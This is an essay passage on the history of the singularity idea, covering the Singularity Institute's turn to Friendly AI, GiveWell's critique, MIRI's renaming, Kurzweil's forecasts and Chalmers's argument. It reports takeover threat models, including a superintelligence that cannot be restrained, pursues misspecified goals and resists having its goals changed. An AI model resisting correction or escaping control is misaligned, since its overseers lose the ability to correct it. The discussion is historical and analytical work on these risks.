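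The argument leaves out the case in which some outcomes really are better than others but the machine doesn't care. Yudkowsky later recognized that he had missed this case because he thought any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it. He had also assumed that whatever compelled an arbitrary mind was what people mean by "right".

By June 2001, Yudkowsky no longer wanted to leave the safety of AI to chance. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, in any AI at or beyond the level where it can make plans in the real world. He thought such systems might quickly and vastly surpass human intelligence. Their safety therefore could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the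 AI by force. Vinge had reached the same view of confinement in 1993. The remaining option was to build an AI that would not want to do harm.

Yudkowsky considered a sceptic's example in which people ask an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem and it converts the solar system into computers to do so, killing everyone. He replied that the story is alarming only because everyone can tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. If builders could give an AI the full understanding that people use to make such judgements, it might not need a list of prohibitions. This reply has a gap, since an AI could understand exactly what people would object to and do it anyway.

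He did not yet oppose speeding up AI. In his policy chapter, he marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus. In July 2001 the institute announced that it had begun developing Flare, the programming language from the original plan.

### The reversal of 2002

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 2001 he wanted Friendly AI "just to be sure" and was still unsure whether a superintelligence could really devote itself to something worthless such as paperclips. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he treated the two as opposites. Then, for a science fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thinking. He looked for what natural selection, intelligence and this fictional effect had in common, and arrived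 at the "optimization process", anything that narrows the future to a small region of what is possible.

An optimizer takes in information, models which actions lead to which outcomes, ranks the outcomes, and acts to bring about those it ranks highest. None of these steps requires wisdom, and the others work equally well with any ranking. Yudkowsky now thought that expecting an AI to realise what its programmers had really meant was assuming that it would think like a human. He re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into all-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

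In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated the decision to stop to late 2002. He had previously argued that going ahead without full knowledge was worth the risk, but now thought the risk would have killed him however good the argument was. He decided that the only safe rule would have been not to proceed until he knew it was safe. This was hard to say in public because AI researchers respected people who had code, or at least a project awaiting funding, and had no category for someone still working out what he needed to know.

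Yudkowsky gave these accounts six years later and warned that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the year. The institute's records suggest a slower change. It cancelled Flare in 2003. In May 2004, its new executive director reported in *The SIAI Voice* that the institute would not start any project that might endanger humanity without proof that the net result would be good for everyone (Emerson, 2004). But the same bulletin described the design for a seed AI as close to completion, advertised for programmers, and included an answer explaining that the way to accelerate the singularity was to accelerate AI.

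In 2007 the institute made Ben Goertzel its director of research. Goertzel wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and the next year the institute helped fund his open-source project OpenCog. Its official purpose changed only in 2010, from developing AGI to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. By then Goertzel was stepping down. The institute had made safety a condition of its own project early on, but it took most of a decade to stop supporting the construction of AGI.

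### Getting the goals right first

The institute settled on an argument that begins with Good's intelligence explosion. Once machines are better than people at designing AI, they may improve themselves faster than anyone can supervise. A machine that far ahead will achieve its goals, and people won't be able to stop it. Its ability to achieve goals doesn't determine what those goals are, so they depend on what its builders put in, deliberately or by accident. People value only a tiny part of what a machine could aim at, and a goal chosen without great care will probably leave out something they value. Builders can't count on correcting the mistake afterwards, because a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal. They must therefore get the goals right before the rapid improvement starts.

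In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm gave a short academic account of the proposal to program an AI to want what people want before it improves beyond control. They explained that this is very difficult because nobody can specify what people want.

If AI improves over decades, people can build imperfect machines, see what goes wrong and fix it, as engineers usually do. They have to succeed at the first attempt only if there is a fast takeoff, which Hanson in 1998 had considered the least supported part of Vinge's idea.

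Like Vinge, the institute expected a fast runaway in intelligence and doubted that people could control it. But it agreed with Bostrom's 1998 comment that people can predict some of what follows.

Vinge's argument about competition was still a problem, because if one team paused to work on safety, a team that didn't care might finish first. Yudkowsky answered in a 2008 essay that a project doesn't become safe by being the best of those available, and that people who raised this objection seemed more afraid of losing the race than of killing everyone. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in a comment that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss important things, and that the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. If he was right, the careful team would finish second,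 and its theory might not apply to the AGI that had already been built.

### Donors, conferences and a blog

The institute had very little money at first. For March and April 2004, Emerson listed major gifts of $7,000 from Edwin Evans and $1,200 from Mikko Rauhala, two one-time gifts of $200, and five monthly donors giving $10 to $150. He sought donors to match $10,000 in donations towards what he called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky.

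In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it found richer supporters. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 in donations during a fundraiser that ended in February 2006, and joined the board of advisers that month. He or his foundation remained an important donor until 2015. In the winter of 2010 to 2011 Evans and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations.

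Thiel also helped start the Singularity Summit with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose bestselling books used "singularity" for the result of exponentially accelerating technology. The institute held its first Summit at Stanford University in May 2006 and its last in October 2012. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at about 1,000 and listed past speakers such as Kurzweil, the Google researcher Peter Norvig and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The conference had begun to make a profit, and some AI founders met their investors there.

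It is less clear how far the Summit spread the institute's own argument. Joshua Fox, a supporter who had followed the institute since 2005, thought the conference had always been off-topic. He wrote in *The Singularity Wars* (Fox, 2013) that speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. Their appearance on stage suggested that the institute was serious, but it did not mean they endorsed its views.

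In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays there, known as the Sequences, on probability, self-deception and the foundations of morality, and finished it in April 2009. The two men also debated the speed of takeoff on the blog in 2008. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, a community site where readers could write their own posts.

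Readers could spend months learning how to think before they reached the argument about AI, and this was deliberate. Someone inside the institute, replying to Fox's history, explained that writing about advanced technology had not attracted enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky had set out to train some. By August 2011 LessWrong had over 100,000 visitors a month, and the institute described the community around it as a critical source of funding and talent. Several larger donors first heard of the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010.

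Unlike the Extropians list, LessWrong gave the idea a large group of people who shared a vocabulary and had worked through the same arguments in detail. But many of them had learned those arguments from one writer, so their agreement was not much independent evidence that he was right.

### GiveWell's assessment

Some of those readers asked GiveWell, which looks for charities where donations do the most good, whether the institute deserved their money. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave a first answer in *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

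The discussion under his post was about what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which someone with no evidence demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If the promised reward is large enough, the expected gain exceeds the loss of the wallet, however unlikely the story. Nick Beckstead defended acting on small probabilities by comparing it to voting. A voter in a swing state may have one chance in ten million of deciding an American presidential election, yet people don't consider voting a swindle. He believed that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average, without counting future generations.

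Karnofsky answered that small probabilities didn't bother him if he trusted the estimate. He would pay, for example, to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But in the institute's case he had no basis for any estimate, and he assigned one only because his mind couldn't handle probabilities low enough to dismiss a vague story.

In 2011 Karnofsky held long exchanges with the institute's staff and with Tallinn. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the first call with Tallinn. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a detailed critique on LessWrong. He wrote that the institute's arguments would probably increase the risk of a catastrophe if people accepted them.

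Karnofsky's first objection accepted most of the institute's reasoning and used it against the proposed solution. Even if the institute built an AGI, had what it believed was an airtight proof that the machine was Friendly, and got a hundred of the world's best-qualified people to check the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers regularly prove a system secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or that they had defined security badly. The institute itself held that a small error would be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory before the world's survival depended on it.

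Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent also carries the action out. Karnofsky believed programmers could nearly always leave out that last step. In his view, a superhuman tool would have no motive to deceive anyone, and people could use it to study how to make agents safe, which might make all the earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary.

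Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to outrun their rivals, much as Vinge had argued in 1993. He replied that developers reckless enough to do that wouldn't use a theory of Friendliness either, so the world would need security measures to stop them. This is a fair point against the institute's strategy at the time, but it also removes much of the reassurance that tools were supposed to provide, because the option of building a tool matters little if competition favours agents.

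Karnofsky also thought the institute had several traits of an ineffective organisation. (In 2009 it had reported the theft of $118,803, more than Thiel's whole match.) Given its finances, he believed withholding donations would probably help its mission more than giving.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, read a draft of the critique and told Karnofsky that he generally found its complaints either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. He put the point about tools in the second group. He and Yudkowsky published fuller replies later that year. The institute had already begun to fix some of the problems. Its 2011 plan called for audited accounts, independent board members and a separate organisation for the rationality training, which became the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012.

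In October 2013 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to ask what they were working on and why. According to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky answered that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem of Friendly AI on its own, so the mission was to "just go do it".

Karnofsky later changed his mind. He had assumed that few AI experts worried about machines' goals because they had good reasons not to, and had thought the distinction between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, he wrote that he dropped this assumption as he got to know AI researchers better and saw how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy later became the largest charitable funder of work on AI risk. Effective altruism, the movement around GiveWell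 and similar groups that tries to do as much good as possible, replaced the institute's early circle of technology investors as the field's main source of donations.

### Selling the name

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. It also acquired the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. Kurzweil had co-founded the company, which taught executives and entrepreneurs about new technology. The announcement did not include the price, but Muehlhauser said the money would help pay for technical research and that the institute was looking to hire mathematicians.

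The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI explained in its announcement that it had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with Singularity University. There is good evidence of this confusion. Fox noticed it among people outside both groups, and had heard graduates of the university say they had been "at Singularity" the previous week. The institute had also sold the brand, so it could hardly keep using it.

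But the institute had been thinking about a new name before the sale. By early September 2012, a staff member had asked LessWrong readers for ideas in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, saying that a new name was at least worth some market testing. The staff member had a friend in Britain who never used "singularity" when talking about AI risk, because people he knew found the version about accelerating change "a bit mental". The staff member thought that perhaps the word should go if it was keeping away the people the institute most wanted to reach. The post also described a potential supporter who had sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves, which the summary did not rely on.

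Journalists made the same mistake. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, John Horgan recalled that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

MIRI's announcement hints at this second motive. Researchers had told the institute they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so it chose a name as general as a university department's. Fox more bluntly congratulated the institute on dropping two taboo words at once, because "artificial intelligence" had also had a poor reputation since the 1990s.

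The staff member who asked for new names had also written that a change within the next year was very unlikely. The institute therefore probably changed its name when it did because of the sale, and it was willing to sell partly because it wanted to escape the word's associations. MIRI said its mission was still to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". Vinge had used almost the same phrase in 1993 to define the Singularity.

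## Ray Kurzweil and the mass audience

Ray Kurzweil took the singularity to a far larger public than Vinge or the Extropians had reached. His inventions included systems that recognise speech and printed text. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalled that he began studying technology trends in the 1970s because he thought most inventions failed through bad timing. He reasoned that an inventor had to anticipate what technology and markets would be like when a product came out.

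In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He treated this as the arrival of human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the singularity in 2045 and defined it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Vinge had defined the singularity by its cause, the creation of superhuman minds. Kurzweil quoted Vinge and Good at length, but he treated superhuman machines as one result of a general acceleration that began long before computers.

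Kurzweil's readers did not need to know anything about AI. He explained exponential growth with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1 per cent of the water and returns to find the lake covered, because seven doublings multiply their area by 128. In an imaginary conversation, a woman from 2004 asks Kurzweil how she will know that the singularity is coming, and he tells her to watch for a million emails in her inbox.

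Kurzweil was also more optimistic than Vinge, who had expected the human era to end. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. Billions of tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect neurons to computers. The machine part of each mind would at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so most thinking would eventually happen in the machine part. Kurzweil still counted the result as human. He discussed the dangers, including hostile AI, but he expected that the AI Vinge had imagined people trying to confine would largely merge with those people.

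The reassurance depends on whether people can link their brains to computers before machines surpass them. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a computer that reached human-level intelligence would necessarily soar past it. He expected computers to reach that level in 2029 and, in his later writing, expected direct links between brains and computers in the 2030s. On this timeline, separate machines would be ahead of everyone for some years, which is the situation Vinge had worried about.

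### Stacked curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) set out the theory behind his predicted dates. He argued that progress speeds up because people use the best tools of one period to build the tools of the next. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.

No single method can grow like this forever. Each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off as engineers exhaust it. Kurzweil argued that engineers then move to a new method, which goes through its own period of fast growth, so a series of S-curves adds up to exponential growth. Computing had already changed methods four times, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors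 on a chip, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. By his count, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

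Kurzweil then extended the law to all of evolution. He saw technology as a continuation of biology and divided the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence through the universe. The singularity begins the fifth epoch. His graph of major events shows the gaps between them shrinking, from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

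He also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade of the twenty-first century counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This matches his well-known claim that the century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress. But while anyone can check how much computing a dollar buys, nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress".

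### Where 2045 comes from

A quantity that grows exponentially eventually passes any given number, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. If it starts at 1 and doubles every year, it is 2^t after t years, or about 1.1 trillion after forty years and 2.2 trillion after forty-one.

Kurzweil's curve is steeper than this, because its doubling time keeps shrinking. If the growth rate itself grows exponentially, successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to

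1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...

The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would still take forever. In Yudkowsky's 1996 arithmetic, each doubling took half as long as the one before, so the total came to four years. Kurzweil accepted that growth would stay finite and said it would only look infinite to people without enhanced minds.

Kurzweil's curve has no natural end, so he had to choose a level of computing power and call it the singularity. AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, reconstructed his steps in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 computations per second, or 10^16 for each of ten billion brains. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s. If the world then spent $1 trillion a year on computers, each year's new machines would match the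 computing power of all human brains. He did not call this the singularity because he thought the change would not yet be profound enough. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s, by which time he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 computations per second. At the same annual spending, each year's new machines would then have a billion times the power of all human brains.

AI Impacts found it unclear why a factor of a billion should mark any particular event, or why the developments of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. Choosing a factor of a thousand instead would put the singularity in the second half of the 2030s on the same figures.

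### Disputes over the curve

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, suggested that Kurzweil might be choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the trends became clearer as he added more points. He asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating device from 1901 gave better value than the computers of 2001. This is a good reply for computers, because the trend is too large for any plausible choice of machines to have produced it.

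It works less well for the graph of evolution, where somebody has to decide what counts as an event. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration in all of them. But modern authors wrote all fifteen, and they know recent history in much more detail than the distant past. The graph also plots each event's age against the time until the next event. That gap can't be longer than the event's age, because the next event has already happened. Recent events can therefore only have short gaps, and any list with few entries for the distant past will seem to accelerate.

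The physicist Theodore Modis, who had reduced the lists to 28 clusters of events, later argued that real growth processes level off. Kurzweil answered that each method levels off but the whole series does not. But his four changes of method in computing are evidence mainly about computing. They don't show that a new method will always be ready when an old one reaches its limit, or that medicine and manufacturing behave the same way.

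Kurzweil also often told audiences that they were living at the point where the curve turns sharply upwards. In 2005 he wrote that progress was beginning to reach this "knee", in 2009 he said it was in the steep part, and in 2024 he wrote that it had entered the steepening part in the early 2020s. A pure exponential has no such point, because it grows by the same percentage every year, and where it seems to turn upwards depends on how someone draws the graph.

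The most serious objection was that more powerful hardware would not by itself produce intelligence. Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that enough computing power was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain. In 2005 he said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected them to understand all the regions in detail within twenty years.

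The neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil was confusing collecting biological data with gaining biological insight, which grows much more slowly. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument did not show that the software and hardware would arrive together. The critics were right about the brain. Twenty years later, nobody has a detailed understanding of how every region works.

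### The forecasts in 2026

Kurzweil's best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, has done well. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he recalled that AI experts surveyed in 2018 had expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. While he was drafting the book, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it in the 2040s or 2050s. By May 2022 their consensus was 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026, which put him, he joked, in the "slow-timelines camp". He also has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a strict version of the Turing test by 2029. By the end of 2026, AI systems could solve famous open problems in mathematics and carry out long programming jobs, so human-level AI by 2029 no longer seemed far-fetched.

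The economist John Quiggin still thought Kurzweil's timetable was too fast. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. The comparison doesn't fit Kurzweil very well, because he has kept the same date for human-level AI since 1999 while other forecasters have moved towards it. In September 2026 he still held to 2029 and 2045, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu, 2026).

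But the law predicted computing power less accurately. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is one doubling about every sixteen months over roughly eighteen years. In 2005 he had said that computing per dollar was doubling every year. At that rate, it would have increased about 260,000-fold. Growth was still exponential, but the doubling time had lengthened, while his theory predicted that it would shorten.

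Going from matching all human brains to exceeding them a billion times takes about thirty doublings, which would last forty years at sixteen months each. Unless growth speeds up a great deal or spending on computers rises enormously, Kurzweil's calculation no longer gives 2045 as the date of the singularity. He kept the date, and in the sequel he described the singularity as the merger that expands people's minds many millions of times.

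Kurzweil was also partly right about how AI would arrive. In 2001 he mentioned that large neural networks could be trained to understand language and then read all the world's literature, which he expected computers to manage by the 2010s. The large language models of the 2020s came from a similar process. Brain scanning, the route he thought most promising, did not produce today's systems.

His forecasts for other technologies were often worse. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would disappear from view and devices in glasses and contact lenses would write images onto the retina. In 2003 he said that drugs to let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight would arrive in five to ten years, but they did not. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports that he claims 86 per cent accuracy for 147 predictions, but he marked them himself. The record suggests that he was right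 to expect a great deal from cheaper computing, but it gives much less support to a law covering all technology.

### A university and a job at Google

The 2005 book also led to the founding of Singularity University. According to the university's *who founded su*, the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis read the book and proposed the school to Kurzweil over dinner. They held a founding conference on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, and Kurzweil announced the university at the TED conference the following February. SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009) named Google as its first corporate founder. Diamandis's own account, HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), names a second corporate founder, ePlanet Ventures, and about a dozen individual backers.

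NASA leased space at Ames to the university, and its first press release listed the centre's director, Pete Worden, among the founders. NASA (2009) later clarified that Worden had hosted the conference and given advice, but that no NASA employee had a financial interest in the university or helped to run it. NASA had also hosted Vinge's talk in 1993, and both times it gave speculative ideas a respectable venue without endorsing them.

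The main course lasted nine weeks and covered ten fields, from biotechnology and energy to law and finance, with AI, robotics and cognitive computing grouped as one field. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that about 40 students would attend the first summer and that the university hoped for 120 the next. The university also offered three-day courses for chief executives and ten-day courses for managers. Its mission was to prepare leaders to use "exponentially advancing technologies" against problems such as poverty and disease, a goal that did not require students to believe that anyone would ever build a superhuman mind.

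Singularity University began as a non-profit and later became a company. The reference entry *Singularity University* describes it as an unaccredited business that sells executive courses and consultancy. By the time it bought the Singularity Summit in 2012, many people in business knew "singularity" mainly as a name for fast-moving technology.

Google, one of the largest AI companies, hired Kurzweil in 2012. Futurism gives his title as a director of engineering, and by 2024 he was a "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary". The hire doesn't show that Google's managers planned around his prediction of a singularity in 2045, since the company could have wanted his expertise in speech and text recognition without sharing his broader views.

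*Time* profiled Kurzweil in 2011. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* said humans might be obsolete by 2045, but Kurzweil had predicted that people would become far more capable by then.

### Three schools

The word "singularity" had begun to change meaning before most readers heard it from Kurzweil. *What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a repost of a letter Yudkowsky had sent to a programming magazine the year before, describes the change. Vinge had used the word to mean that prediction fails once superhuman minds exist. Other people then tried to calculate the date, and one well-known estimate compared Moore's Law with the brain's processing power and arrived at 2035. Others, including Yudkowsky, wondered half-seriously whether intelligence would go to infinity afterwards. The two ideas blended until any graph that shot upwards could count as a singularity, even one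 of world population, which fitted a curve that reached infinity in 2029 and had nothing to do with intelligence.

By 2007 Yudkowsky had stopped insisting that "singularity" had one true meaning. He divided the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past suggests | Progress follows smooth curves that let people date new technologies, including AI | Kurzweil |
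| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can improve intelligence further | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, leading quickly to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. If technology accelerates, people will probably build smarter minds sooner. Those minds can then speed up technology and improve themselves, and a world they shape will probably be stranger than one shaped by humans alone.

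The strong claims conflict. A forecast that extends today's trend in computing to 2099, well past the creation of smarter-than-human AI, is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true. If the strong explosion claim is true, the forecast is far too slow, because machines working at electronic speed would quickly outpace a trend set by human engineers. The explosion claim also conflicts with total unpredictability, since it predicts that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves.

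Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Someone who believes in a rapid explosion would ask what the machines would be doing for those sixteen years. Kurzweil replied that his curve already accounted for self-improvement, because machines would take over when human engineers became too slow to keep up the acceleration. He needs self-improvement to keep the trend going, whereas believers in a fast takeoff expect it to break the trend. Data on progress by human engineers cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what happens when humans stop doing the work.

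Vinge's school is the hardest to defend in its strong form, which claims complete unpredictability. Vinge himself backed away from that claim in 1998, and a spectator who can't predict a chess computer's next move can still predict that it will win.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by a fourth meaning, used by people who had only heard that some nerds expected something enormous to happen and took the idea for a religion. He eventually told readers of his website to forget the word, because it had picked up unsavoury associations and his work had little to do with Moore's Law.

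Few people followed his advice. In November 2026, Kahn (2026) used the word in the *Fortune* article *Welcome to the singularity* to mean a time when AI drives change faster than people can keep up, which is close to Kurzweil's meaning. Two weeks later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In the *Newsweek* article *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) described the singularity as a point at which AI passes beyond human control and comprehension, and noted that people also use the word as a synonym for an intelligence explosion. He added that it has no agreed threshold and no set date, although Kurzweil had proposed both in 2005.

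## How philosophers restated the idea as an argument

While popular use made "singularity" vaguer, a few academic philosophers tried to make the idea more exact by breaking Good's short passage into premises. Anyone who rejected the conclusion then had to say which premise was false.

In a 1998 paper, Nick Bostrom narrowed the subject to how long it would take to build a superintelligence. People could debate that without deciding whether technology as a whole was accelerating or whether the future would become unpredictable. He argued, partly from estimates of the brain's computing power, that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

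By 2003 Bostrom was more worried about the goals a superintelligence might have. In his earlier comment on Vinge, he had found it hard to imagine anyone building a machine that turns the universe into park benches. His 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI considered how a well-meaning team could make a mistake in a superintelligence's goals that leads it to turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he still saw a reason to build superintelligence early, because it might protect people from nanotechnology and other dangers.

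Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. Until it closed in 2024, it gave academic posts to people who worked on such questions. Anders Sandberg joined him there, and in 2008 they published a study of what copying a human brain into a computer would require. But most academics still ignored the subject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named only four who had discussed it (Bostrom, Hanson, Moravec and Douglas Hofstadter) and suspected that the others avoided it because it seemed speculative.

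### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers is an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), he recalled first coming across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He wrote his 2010 paper after the Singularity Summit invited him to speak. He said that others had already discussed the paper's main themes, mostly outside universities, and that he wanted to examine them more rigorously.

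He used three terms. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

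So there will be AI++. Each step holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. His loose timetable makes the premises easier to accept. It also removes much of what made Vinge's version alarming, since Vinge described the last step as taking months or days.

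Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who do have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Searle had argued that a perfect simulation might still have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

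The second premise holds if people build the first AI with what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He pointed out that biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying brains has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning seems extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Someone who rejects this premise has to explain why progress should stop near the human level.

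The third premise restates Good's intelligence explosion. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some margin, it is also a better designer than they were, so it can build a machine that exceeds it by at least the same margin. That machine can do the same, and the series eventually passes any level of intelligence, including AI++.

This needs an assumption that Good's definition does not include. The assumption, which Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, even infinitely many generations end up only about 21 per cent above the start.

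The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, steady 10 per cent gains become equal additions, each a smaller share of the total than the last. Chalmers accepted that the argument would almost always fail on some rescaled measure, and asked only for a measure that fits ordinary intuitions.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not depend on general intelligence, which many researchers doubt is a single thing. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability. Other abilities will then grow too, if they are correlated with it. Chalmers thought it was an open question which of the abilities people care about, such as those used in science or war, would improve along with programming.

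### Speed and defeaters

Chalmers separated the intelligence explosion from what he called the speed explosion. Yudkowsky's 1996 arithmetic describes only a speed explosion, because it makes the computers faster but not more intelligent. An intelligence explosion could happen slowly, with each new generation taking decades. The two are logically independent, but a speed explosion would accelerate an intelligence explosion. If each generation takes two years of subjective work to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four calendar years. Chalmers did not expect this to happen literally, because of physical limits, but he thought machines might get close to those limits.

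Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious obstacle built into the process, but he thought it more likely that the process would stop because people or the machines chose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not prevent AI+ (AI of greater than human intelligence), because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993. Chalmers thought such a ban was possible but doubted it could succeed indefinitely.

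### Twenty-six commentaries

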